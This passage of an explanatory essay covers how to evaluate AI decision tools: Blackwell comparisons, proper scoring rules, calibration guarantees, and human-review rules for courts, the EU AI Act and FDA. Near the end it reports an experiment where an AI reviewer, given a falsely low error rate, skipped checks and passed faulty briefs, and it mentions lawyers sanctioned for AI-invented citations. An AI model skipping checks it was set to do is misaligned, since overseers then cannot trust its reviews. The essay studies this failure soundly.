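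A hypothetical Tool 3 runs Tool 1 and then deletes half of its flags at random, so it flags 40% of ineligible claimants and 5% of eligible ones. Nobody should prefer it to Tool 1, because anyone who has Tool 1 can toss a coin to decide whether to ignore each flag, and then do whatever they would have done with Tool 3. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* uses this kind of imitation to prove the easy half of the theorem, which is that a source is at least as good for every decision as a degraded version of it. The hard half is the converse, that if one source is at least as good as another for every decision, there must be a way of degrading it into the other.

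No such link exists between Tools 1 and 2. To cut Tool 1's false flags from 10% of eligible claimants to 0.2% by deleting flags at random, the agency would have to keep only one flag in fifty. It would then catch 1.6% of ineligible claimants, compared with 30% for Tool 2. Adding flags to Tool 2 at random until it caught 80% of ineligible claimants, as Tool 1 does, would also flag most eligible claimants.

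For tools with two possible results, Blackwell's test compares the probabilities those results lead to. One tool is at least as good as another for every decision if its lower probability is no higher than the other's and its higher probability is no lower. Tool 1 leaves the agency with a 5% or a 67% chance that a claimant is ineligible, and Tool 2 with a 15% or a 97% chance. Tool 1 is better for clearing people and Tool 2 is better for picking out people to refuse, so neither is better for every decision. Tool 3's probabilities, 14% and 67%, lie within Tool 1's range, so Tool 1 is at least as good as Tool 3 for every decision.

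The theorem also shows when a single ranking does no harm. If a new model makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than the old one, every rational user of this sort of tool will do at least as well with it, so there is no need to discuss how harmful each kind is.

Many pairs of tools can't be ranked this way. *Testing Single Crossing Property with Stochastic Choice Data* (2025), an economics paper, calls Blackwell's ranking "severely partial" and notes that more pairs can be ranked when the class of decisions is narrower. For instance, if every agency had to be at least 60% sure before refusing a claim, none would do better with Tool 1 than with Tool 2.

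Evaluators often don't know which decision a tool will inform. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) recommends Blackwell's comparison in that case. When that comparison doesn't rank one tool above the other, evaluators can still compare them at each decision threshold, as doctors do with graphs called decision curves. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) applies this approach to people's judgements in medical classification, on the grounds that there is otherwise "no context-free ranking".

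A company that sells one model to many customers may still want a single number for comparing models. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) provides one for a company that doesn't know its customers' payoffs. The "informativeness gap" is the greatest advantage one forecasting model has over another in any decision, after rescaling so that no action's payoff differs by more than 1 between outcomes. For the two benefit tools, Tool 1's greatest advantage is 0.15, for a user who would act once the probability reaches 15%. Tool 2's greatest advantage is 0.04, for a user who would act once it reaches 67%. A company that chose the tool with the larger advantage would release Tool 1, which is useless to an agency that must be 90% sure before it refuses a claim.

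### What the agency has to know

The calculation depends on how bad each mistake is, but a rough estimate is often enough. Tool 2 is the better choice whenever a wrongful refusal is between 1.28 and 37.5 times as bad as a wrongful approval, so people who disagree about whether the ratio is 5 or 20 can still agree to buy it. If the agency chooses Tool 2 and the true ratio turns out to be 1, its loss is 0.022 per case higher than with Tool 1.

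The consequences of an error are much harder to weigh when nobody knows what a reader will do with a text. Douglas recounts that Carl Hempel, the philosopher who named inductive risk, thought it considerably harder to value the outcomes of accepting a scientific hypothesis when no particular action follows from it. When the use of a general-purpose chatbot's answer is unknown, as it often is, a fixed minimum accuracy is more practical than a threshold based on guesses about the reader.

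The agency also needs to know how common ineligibility is. If only one claimant in fifty were ineligible, a claimant flagged by Tool 2 would have a 75% chance of being ineligible, instead of 97%, and one flagged by Tool 1 only a 14% chance. Neither flag would justify a refusal if wrongly refusing an eligible claimant is nine times as bad as wrongly paying an ineligible one. An agency could therefore buy the right tool for one benefit, use it for another with fewer ineligible claimants, and refuse many more eligible people for each ineligible one it caught.

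High stakes also make testing harder. If Tool 2 flagged 1% of eligible claimants instead of 0.2%, the agency could be only 88% sure that a flagged claimant was ineligible, and the tool would also be worthless at a cost of 9. A trial on 100 eligible claimants could easily miss the difference, because even at the higher rate there would be a 37% chance of no false flags. A decision-relative standard may require much larger tests than an agency would need to compare the tools' overall accuracy.

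A tool's value also depends on what the agency can do with the claimants it flags. Suppose the agency can interview a claimant at a cost of 0.3 and always learn whether they are eligible, while a wrongful refusal still costs 9. Interviewing all 10,000 claimants would cost 3,000, which is more than the 2,000 the agency loses by approving everyone. Interviewing only the 2,400 whom Tool 1 flags costs 720, and the 400 ineligible claimants it misses cost another 400, for a total of 1,120. Tool 1 therefore saves 880, or 0.088 per case. With Tool 2, refusing flagged claimants outright is still slightly cheaper than interviewing them, so its value stays at 0.046 per case. The interview option makes Tool 1, which was worthless without it, more valuable than Tool 2.

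Finally, the calculation assumes that users respond rationally. Information can't hurt rational users, because they can ignore it, but a caseworker may refuse a claim because the screen shows a flag. If a wrongful refusal costs 9 and caseworkers refused everyone Tool 1 flagged, the 800 wrongful refusals would cost 7,200 and the 400 wrongful approvals another 400, for a total nearly four times the cost of having no tool. Even if they acted on only one flag in ten, chosen at random, the agency would lose 0.056 per case compared with having no tool, more than Tool 2 would have saved it. If flags are used only to refuse claims, the agency could prevent this loss by hiding every flag with less than a 90% chance of being right, which would mean hiding all of Tool 1's flags.

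## The case for calibrated probabilities that any user can act on

An agency that knows its own confidence threshold can hide flags that fall below it. But a developer whose model serves thousands of organisations doesn't know each one's threshold, and a rule strict enough for one could make the model useless to another. The developer could instead attach a probability to each claim and let each user decide whether it is high enough to act on.

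Jeffrey (1956), replying to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide how to act on them. Suppose a sample from a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician wants to know whether to inoculate a child with the batch, and a veterinarian whether to inoculate a pet monkey. The evidence may be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist who simply declares the batch safe or unsafe can't serve both. The scientist could judge the two cases separately or give both people the same probability. Jeffrey thought the case for reporting probabilities was especially strong for scientific laws, which bear on too many different decisions for anyone to judge each one.

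Jeffrey also considered using the strictest standard that anyone might need, which is close to John's advice to scientists who address the public. He objected that this standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. In the pesticide example, if scientists published the 80% probability instead of staying silent, the beekeeper would move the hives and the farmer would carry on.

Rudner objected that assigning a probability to a hypothesis means accepting another hypothesis, about what that probability is. Jeffrey replied that it is no more a scientist's job to accept hypotheses about probabilities than to accept any others. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, along with the fact that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached. He allowed that these difficulties might be fatal.

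Rudner's objection also applies to AI in practice, because somebody has to decide that a model's probabilities are good enough to publish. Suppose that only 70% of the claims a model rates as 80% likely are true. This error doesn't harm a user whose threshold for acting is 60% or 90%, but it misleads one whose threshold is 75%. The tolerable error therefore still depends on the decision. But probabilities have an advantage over unqualified statements, because researchers can measure the error and work out how much it could harm a user.

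### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule assigns a forecaster a penalty once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, (*x* − *p*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster believes that a claimant is 70% likely to be ineligible. Stating 70% brings an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Stating 90% brings 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. In general, if the true probability is *q*, the expected penalty is

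*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The forecaster can't do anything about the first part, and the second part is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

Some natural-looking scores fail this test. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the example of drawing a ball from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. If the penalty is the absolute difference between each probability and the outcome, summed over the colours, a forecaster who gives each colour one third is penalised 4/3, while one who gives every colour zero is penalised only 1, even though one of the colours is certain to be drawn.

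A proper score also penalizes a model for failing to separate answers that are likely to be right from those that are not, which calibration does not measure. Suppose Models D and E each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model D gives every answer a 70% probability. Model E gives 60 answers a 90% probability and gets 54 of them right, and gives the other 40 a 40% probability and gets 16 right. Both models are perfectly calibrated. The table shows their Brier scores, where lower is better, and what each model is worth to two users who gain 1 from acting on a right answer. One user loses 1 from acting on a wrong answer and so needs 50% confidence, while the other loses 4 and needs 80%.

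| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | (0.6 × 0.09) + (0.4 × 0.24) = 0.15 |
| Gain for the user who needs 50% | 70 − 30 = 40 | 54 − 6 = 48 |
| Gain for the user who needs 80% | 0 | 54 − (6 × 4) = 30 |

Model D gives its average in every case, like the benefits models that gave every decision 95%, and the more cautious user has to ignore Model D. By Blackwell's test, Model E is at least as good as Model D for every user.

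### Choosing a score means choosing decisions

There are infinitely many proper scores, and they can rank the same models differently. In *A general method for comparing probability assessors*, Schervish (1989) proved a theorem that explains what it means to choose one over another. Levinstein explains the theorem with an example about an umbrella.

Alice loses 1 if she carries an umbrella in the rain, 2 if she carries it on a dry day, 4 if she leaves it at home and it rains, and nothing if she leaves it at home on a dry day. She should carry it when the probability of rain is above 40%. She loses 3 more than with the better choice if she leaves it at home on a wet day, and 2 more if she carries it on a dry day. A score that penalized a forecaster by those amounts would be proper but crude, because forecasts of 41% and 99% lead Alice to do the same thing and would get the same penalty.

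Most people don't know which decisions they will face. They can add up the penalties from every decision they might face, giving more weight to those that are likelier or have more at stake. The total is again a proper score. If *m*(*q*) is the weight on decisions with a threshold of *q*, the penalties for stating a probability *x* are

- the integral of (1 − *q*) *m*(*q*) from *x* to 1, if the event happens
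- the integral of *q* *m*(*q*) from 0 to *x*, if it doesn't.

When *m*(*q*) is 2 for every threshold, these come to (1 − *x*)² and *x*², which is the Brier score. The Brier score therefore weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score, which is −ln *x* when the event happens, comes from the weight 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), so a 99% threshold counts about 25 times as much as a 50% one. Conversely, the theorem shows that almost any proper score corresponds to some weighting of decisions, so anyone who picks a score is also choosing, perhaps unintentionally, how much each decision matters.

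If the agency turns the two benefit tools' results into calibrated probabilities, Tool 1 has the better Brier score, 0.091 against 0.121. Yet Tool 1 is useless to an agency that must be 90% sure before it refuses a claim. It can still have the better score because only a tenth of the Brier score's weight falls on thresholds of 90% or more.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) suggests averaging only over the thresholds that users might plausibly have. For a biopsy, these might run from 5% to 20%. For the two benefit tools, averaging from 70% to 95% would put Tool 2 ahead. This requires only a rough idea of how harmful each kind of error is, so people who disagree about the exact threshold can still agree on the range.

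Aggregate accuracy, by comparison, measures performance only at a threshold of 50%. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the evaluations used accuracy. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score and fewer than 5% the logarithmic score.

### Promises to users the developer has never met

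A developer that doesn't know its users may want a guarantee that covers all of them. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) show in *U-Calibration* that a good result on one proper score doesn't provide this. In their example, an event happens half the time. One forecaster always states 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time, for a Brier score of 0.20. Another always states 50%, for a worse score of 0.25. A gambler must bet in every round. A bet on the event wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet against it wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. If the forecast is always 50%, the gambler always bets on the event and makes an average of 0.4 a round. The gambler would average only 0.3 by following the forecaster with the better score, because a fifth of the bets against the event lose 0.9.

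Calibration limits how much a user can lose by trusting forecasts instead of relying on the event's overall frequency. Researchers measure calibration error by grouping forecasts by their stated probability, finding the gap between that probability and the actual frequency in each group, and averaging the gaps. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a user's payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the loss per decision is at most four times the calibration error. With an error of 1 percentage point, no such user loses more than 0.04 per decision.

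But calibration error can also rise when no user is worse off. Suppose a forecaster who rightly gives 50% every time starts moving each forecast a tiny, slightly different distance towards the truth. Every number now appears only once, next to an outcome of 0 or 1, so the measured error jumps from zero to about 50 points. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore measure users' losses directly. Their U-calibration error is the most that any user with limited payoffs could lose by trusting the forecasts instead of the overall frequency. An evaluator can estimate it within a factor of two by checking only simple decisions with a single threshold, one threshold at a time.

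Many questions have more than two possible answers. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) consider a service that sells hospitals a model for classifying skin lesions in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*. The model is fully calibrated if, among patients who receive the same list of probabilities, each disease occurs at the listed rate. The number of possible lists grows so fast with the number of diseases that nobody could collect enough cases to check this.

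Developers usually check only whether the model's top answer is right as often as its stated confidence implies. Zhao and colleagues prove this weaker check is enough only for users who choose between giving an answer and saying "I don't know", and for whom all wrong answers are equally bad. Suppose a model gives two patients a 70% chance of a harmless mole. For one patient the remaining 30% is melanoma, and for the other it is a different harmless growth. The confidence in the top answer is the same, but a doctor would treat the two patients differently.

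Zhao and colleagues instead propose decision calibration, which covers every user who chooses among a limited number of actions. With decision-calibrated probabilities, users do best by acting as if the probabilities were true, rather than by following a rule suited to somebody else's losses. The loss they calculate from the probabilities also matches, on average, the loss they incur. An algorithm achieves this by looking for the set of decisions for which the predictions are furthest off on average, correcting those predictions, and repeating.

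In a test with seven types of skin lesion, the model was about 90% accurate, but a hospital using its probabilities to decide whom to treat would have had much greater losses than it expected. After the correction, expected and actual losses nearly matched. The decisions improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that the hospital could predict its losses. The method may also be hard to scale. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that checking decision calibration exactly can take an impractical amount of computation, even when users choose between only two actions.

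A model can pass both of these tests by giving everyone the same overall frequencies, as Model D does. Omniprediction, which Gopalan and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a stronger requirement. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (Lu, Roth and Shi, 2025) explains that a single model must let every user in a broad class do about as well as the best rule from some reference set, even though each user might prefer a different rule. For example, one agency might want a simple rule based on income and hours worked that avoids wrongful refusals, and another might want a rule that catches more ineligible claimants. An omnipredictor would serve each agency about as well as the rule in the reference set that best suits its aims, without the developer knowing those aims. This guarantee helps little if all the rules in the reference set are poor.

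### Small errors near a threshold

A model can be very close to perfectly calibrated and still lead someone to the wrong decision every time. In *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025) imagine a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on the half of days that stay dry and 49.99% on the half when it rains. Moving each forecast by a hundredth of a percentage point, to 50%, would make the forecaster perfectly calibrated. But a person who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% makes the wrong choice every day.

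In 2024, Hu and Wu proposed a measure that detects such cases, the Calibration Decision Loss. It is the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could have gained by first correcting each stated probability to how often the event happened when that probability was given. In the umbrella example, the correction would take the user from always wrong to always right, so the loss is as large as possible. Hu and Wu also found a forecasting method that keeps the average loss after *T* forecasts to roughly 1/√*T*, ignoring slowly growing factors, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. No method can guarantee that ordinary calibration error will fall so fast, so protecting users is easier than calibrating in the usual sense.

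Hartline and colleagues show how to repair a nearly calibrated model by adding a little random noise to its probabilities. The noise hides the difference between 50.01% and 49.99%, so the umbrella carrier is right about half the time, as with a constant forecast of 50%. But if the forecasts are a distance *ε* from calibration, the remaining loss can be of the order of √*ε*, which is 0.01 when *ε* is 0.0001. No repair of this kind can do much better.

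A developer also has to demonstrate its guarantee on a finite set of test cases. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, prove that no measure can both protect every user who takes the probabilities at face value and give reliable results on a finite sample. If a model never states exactly the same probability twice, each probability has only one outcome to compare it with, and even a perfectly calibrated model looks as though it could have done much better. Bairaktari and colleagues propose that users round the probabilities before acting on them, for example by treating 71.3% and 71.8% alike. Their measure protects users who round suitably, and a developer can estimate it from close to the smallest possible number of cases. The guarantee then depends partly on users following the rounding instructions.

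Lu and colleagues extend these guarantees to risk-averse users and to outcomes with several dimensions, such as a claimant's income, health and housing costs. For users in general, though, the number of cases needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Most of these guarantees also hold only on average. Zhao and colleagues warn that a guarantee to a hospital about its patients as a whole isn't a guarantee to any one patient. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 benefit claimants a 95% chance of being ineligible, and 950 of them are. The 50 eligible people could all be among 100 claimants with irregular earnings. Only half of that group would then be ineligible, and an agency that refuses everyone above 90% would wrongly refuse the other half. Researchers have developed a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires calibration within many groups at once, but it can only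 protect groups that are identifiable from the available data.

### Text with no single event to forecast

All of these results assume that an event either happens or doesn't, and that somebody eventually observes which. A summary of an asylum interview isn't a forecast of one such event. If a model gives the summary an 80% chance of being right, "right" could mean that every sentence matches the transcript, that nothing important is missing, or that a caseworker who reads it will reach the right decision. Specialists can check whether the summary matches the transcript, but they have to read both. Nobody may ever find out whether the applicant's account was true, in which case nobody can check whether a probability attached to it was calibrated.

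Attaching a probability to every sentence doesn't tell a user how likely the whole output is to be right. Suppose a summary has 20 sentences, each with a calibrated 95% chance of being right. If errors occur independently, the chance that the whole summary is right is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%. If the errors all occur in the same 5% of summaries, it is 95%. A caseworker who needs the whole summary to be right can't tell which figure applies.

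In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its output can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. They first trained a version of Llama 2 to include phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of" in its text, then rewarded it for writing passages that led to calibrated answers. The resulting model was better calibrated than models trained for factual accuracy alone, and about as accurate.

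This treats a passage of free text as a forecast of the answers to a set of questions, so the guarantee covers only questions like those in the set. A model that does well on general-knowledge questions may not write interview summaries that help a caseworker judge whether an applicant was detained. Calibration can also fail to reveal omissions. If a summary leaves out an applicant's detention, the caseworker may estimate a 20% chance of detention because that is the rate across all cases. Such estimates can be perfectly calibrated over many files even though the caseworker has missed that this applicant was detained.

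Readers may also come away with a different probability from the model's own. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. Readers tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy and were worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. If a model is 60% sure but its fluent explanation leaves a reader 85% sure, a reader who needs to be 80% sure will act, even if the model is well calibrated. Changing the wording to reflect the model's confidence reduced both problems. This works only if the model's internal confidence is informative and its wording follows that confidence, and models don't always act on their own confidence.

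Devic and colleagues (2025), in *From Calibration to Collaboration*, reviewed 40 methods for measuring language models' uncertainty and concluded that the field was often working on the wrong problem. Researchers tested their methods on benchmarks unlike real tasks and used scores that don't necessarily show whether the estimates help anyone decide. They also mostly considered uncertainty that comes from gaps in a model's knowledge. But the answer to a caseworker's question may be uncertain because the applicant's reply was ambiguous, and a model with complete knowledge of the transcript would still have to convey that uncertainty.

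An agency could give caseworkers the AI summaries, ask them for probabilities on the questions that decide claims, and score their answers against the full transcripts, using only the thresholds at which the agency acts. Leaving out a fact needed to answer one of those questions would then count against the tool. Evaluators miss such omissions when they score only the sentences the model wrote.

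## The case for relying on human review

A caseworker who reads the full transcript can notice that an AI summary left out the applicant's detention. Many institutions rely on this kind of check. They treat an AI output as a draft, like a memo from a trainee, and don't expect it to be accurate enough to act on. The version that a competent person has reviewed and signed must be accurate, and that person is responsible for any mistakes that remain.

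Unlike the developer, the reviewer usually knows which decision the document is for and has the evidence the model worked from. A court can also fine or suspend a lawyer for carelessness, which it can't do to a model. Institutions don't have to agree on a benchmark or a confidence threshold before they start using AI, because they already have rules about who signs which documents.

### Signing a court filing

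In US federal trial courts, a lawyer who signs a filing vouches for it under Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules. Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* argues that courts therefore need no special rule for AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, a court used Rule 11 to punish lawyers who hadn't read and verified their AI-generated filing.

On 20 November 2026 the Tenth Circuit, based in Denver, became the first federal appeals court to adopt a rule on AI-assisted filings, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, describes the terms. Lawyers and people representing themselves may still use AI, but they must certify that a human checked the document before they filed it. The check must confirm that every cited authority exists, that quotations and citations are accurate, and that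 the cited decisions support the arguments. Statements of fact need support in the case record.

According to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), the court's clerk acknowledged that lawyers already had to check their filings but said the court kept receiving AI-assisted documents that nobody had checked properly. In February the court had fined a Maryland lawyer $1,000 over a brief that cited several nonexistent cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026).

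The penalties can be much heavier than that. According to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026), the court can treat the affected issue as waived, strike out the document, dismiss the appeal or uphold the decision under appeal. It can also fine the offender or make them pay some of the other side's legal fees. РАПСИ adds that the court can punish the lawyer who signed, the client, or both, so a client could lose an appeal because a lawyer didn't look up a citation.

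Courts differ on who must do the checking. The *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, issued by a federal judge in the District of Colorado, requires a signature from everyone who helped draft a filing, but lets "the filer or another human" review the AI's wording. Delegating the work doesn't remove the signer's responsibility. Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations* reports on two immigration lawyers who admitted they hadn't vetted the citations in briefs by unlicensed writers.

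The Tenth Circuit's rule requires the same checks in a deportation case as in a dispute over an unpaid bill, however good the model is. In effect, this is a single standard for all uses, applied to the filing rather than the AI output. The checks cover only what the document contains, so a lawyer could complete them all even if the model had left out the client's best argument.

### Oversight as a design requirement

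The European Union's AI Act makes the companies that build AI systems partly responsible for human oversight. The first paragraph of Article 14, reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The systems that the Act classes as high-risk include some tools for hiring, credit and asylum decisions.

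The fourth paragraph on the European Commission's *Article 14* page says that overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. The article mentions this danger particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions.

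An overseer can be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it, and the article sets no share of errors that an overseer should catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer has recognised automation bias. A company could train its staff about the bias and satisfy much of the article without checking whether they catch more errors.

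Article 14 is more specific about identifying people from biometric data such as their faces. According to DATUREX's copy of the fifth paragraph, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match has some of its most serious consequences.

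### Software that a doctor can check

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether health professionals can review the basis for its recommendations. Congress excluded some software for these professionals from the definition. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it reissued on 29 January. To be excluded, software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information and support a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. One of its purposes must also be to let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

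FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies. It also recommends that the output show the doctor when a patient's data are missing or corrupted.

FDA doesn't think software for urgent decisions can meet the last condition, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation. It says urgency also worsens automation bias, which can lead a doctor to follow bad advice or overlook something the software didn't mention. FDA therefore doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain, but it would regulate a version for acute back pain after an injury. The law firm Covington points out that FDA hasn't said when a decision becomes time-critical.

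Software that advises doctors can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if they can check its advice, even when the decision is serious. For example, software that lists approved chemotherapy drugs for a confirmed cancer can be exempt, although a mistake could be fatal, because an oncologist has time to compare the list with the guidelines.

That comparison is possible because guidelines exist. Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, argue that the approach suits software that follows explicit rules, but that it is less clear whether it suits AI that finds complex patterns in proprietary data. A doctor can't easily retrace a pattern drawn from thousands of other patients' records. The condition also concerns what the software is for, so a product can satisfy it even if busy doctors never open the explanation.

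### How much checking is worthwhile

A reviewer still has to decide how long to spend on each draft. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works this out with a model from search theory. In the main example, a reviewer takes 5 minutes on average to find an error if there is one, and repairing it takes 10 minutes. An error that passes review takes up 600 minutes of somebody's time later.

Finding an error therefore saves 590 minutes. While an error remains in the draft, the reviewer has about a one-in-five chance per minute of finding it. If a share *q* of drafts contain an error, each minute at the start of a check saves about *q* × 590 / 5 minutes. This is more than the minute spent when

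*q* > 5 / (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85%

Drafts from a model with an error rate below 0.85% aren't worth checking. If the error rate *q* is higher, the reviewer should check for just long enough to bring the chance of an unnoticed error down to 0.85%. After *V* minutes of checking, that chance is *q* × e^(−*V*/5), so the best checking time is 5 × ln(*q* / 0.0085) minutes. The table applies this formula to four models.

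| Drafts with an error | Minutes of checking | Share of errors caught | Drafts that go out with an error | Average total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 | 96% | 0.85% | 22.8 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% | 18.3 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% | 9.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% | 3.0 |

The total includes checking, repairs and the later harm from errors that get through. Lowering the model's error rate from 20% to 2% saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but the same number of faulty drafts go out. The reviewer checks less, so the whole benefit of the better model is saved time. Better models reduce the number of errors that get through only once they are accurate enough not to need checking.

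Making drafts easier to check does reduce the number of errors reviewers miss. Suppose the tool linked every sentence of a summary to the relevant passage in the transcript, cutting the average time to find an error from 5 minutes to 2. The threshold would fall to 0.34%. With a model that is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer would check for 6.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and still miss fewer than half as many errors.

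The formula also includes the time lost to an escaped error, so relying on review still requires considering the stakes. If an escaped error meant a loss of 60 minutes instead of 600, checking would be worthwhile only when more than 10% of drafts were wrong. At 6,000 minutes, it would be worthwhile above 0.08%. A sensible reviewer therefore applies a standard that depends on the decision, whether or not the institution has one. But reviewers may count only their own losses. If a caseworker loses 60 of the 600 minutes and the applicant loses the rest, the caseworker has no reason to check drafts with a 10% error rate. Fining or suspending lawyers who file unchecked briefs brings their own loss from an error closer to the total loss.

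### What the result assumes

Lijo assumes that each draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs always work and that there are no false alarms. Lijo also assumes that the reviewer knows the model's true error rate, accounts for all the harm a missed error would cause, decides in advance how long to check, and is equally likely to find a remaining error in each minute of checking.

Some of these assumptions matter more than others. If the reviewer stops at the first error found, the share of faulty drafts that go out is slightly higher for a more accurate model (0.84% for a model that is wrong 2% of the time, compared with 0.60% for one that is wrong 30% of the time). The share also varies with the model if errors become easier or harder to find as the check goes on.

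The result does not hold when a reviewer can finish the search. A lawyer who looks up all 20 cases cited in a brief will find every invented one. The Tenth Circuit's requirement that cited cases exist can be checked this way. Deciding whether each case supports the argument takes more judgement, and a reviewer looking for omissions has no list to work through. Lijo hasn't tested the prediction that better models leave the number of errors that escape review unchanged.

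If the other assumptions hold, reviewers who overestimate a model's accuracy will check no more than they should, and usually less, and will let through at least as many errors, whatever the pattern of detection. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time but the reviewer believes it is wrong 1% of the time. The reviewer checks for less than a minute, and 8.5% of drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%. This saves about 12 minutes of working time per draft but raises the total loss by 33.5 minutes. Believing that the error rate is ten times higher than it is adds only about 7 minutes to the total loss, so it is better to trust a model too little than too much.

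### When checking can stop

An agency that wants to stop checking a model's drafts has to show that the model's error rate is below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85%, that takes about 352 audited drafts with no errors, because a model with a true error rate of 0.85% would produce a run like that only 5% of the time. The audited drafts must come from the same kind of task, so a clean record on tenancy letters wouldn't justify leaving asylum summaries unchecked.

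Even a model that is accurate enough may fail this test. One that is wrong 0.5% of the time has only about a one in six chance of getting through 352 audits without an error. If an escaped error took up 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the agency would need nearly 3,600 clean audits.

Until then, the time spent on review limits how much time AI can save. Lijo takes figures from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, in which experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review an output. Even if a model produced perfect drafts instantly, experts who spent that long reviewing each one could work at most 3.7 times as fast.

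To judge whether a tool is worth using, Lijo suggests dividing the time it saves per task by the increase in escaped errors per task. The result is the largest loss per escaped error, measured in time, at which the tool is still worth using. In the Home Office pilots, caseworkers with AI summaries got through each transcript 23 minutes faster. If the summaries led to one extra wrong decision in every 100, the tool would be worth using only if the loss from each extra wrong decision was equivalent to less than 2,300 minutes, or about 38 hours. A refusal that went to appeal could easily exceed that, even before counting the harm to the applicant.

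### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI system, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than on people. It reviewed financial briefs that another AI had drafted. Each brief gave three figures for each of three companies, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking every figure took nine lookups. Lijo told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours of lost time. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worth doing when more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

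When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it mostly followed this arithmetic. It checked nothing in three out of four reviews when the rate was 2%, and checked every figure when the rate was 10% or higher. It hardly ever checked only some of the figures, although the search model predicts that checking increases gradually with the error rate.

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts with an error rate of 30% but told it that the rate was 3%. It looked up nothing in 29 of the reviews and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the drafts. When it was given the true rate, it let none through. Understating the error rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added an average of 135 minutes later.

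The reviewer was equally good at recognising errors in both cases. Every time it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. It missed errors only when it hadn't looked up such a line, so more training in spotting mistakes would not have helped.

A warning didn't help much either. In another 40 reviews, Lijo also told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified but then checked nothing, and errors still got through in 17.5% of the briefs. If people behave similarly, making them aware of automation bias, as Article 14 calls for, may help less than giving them an accurate error rate for their specific task.

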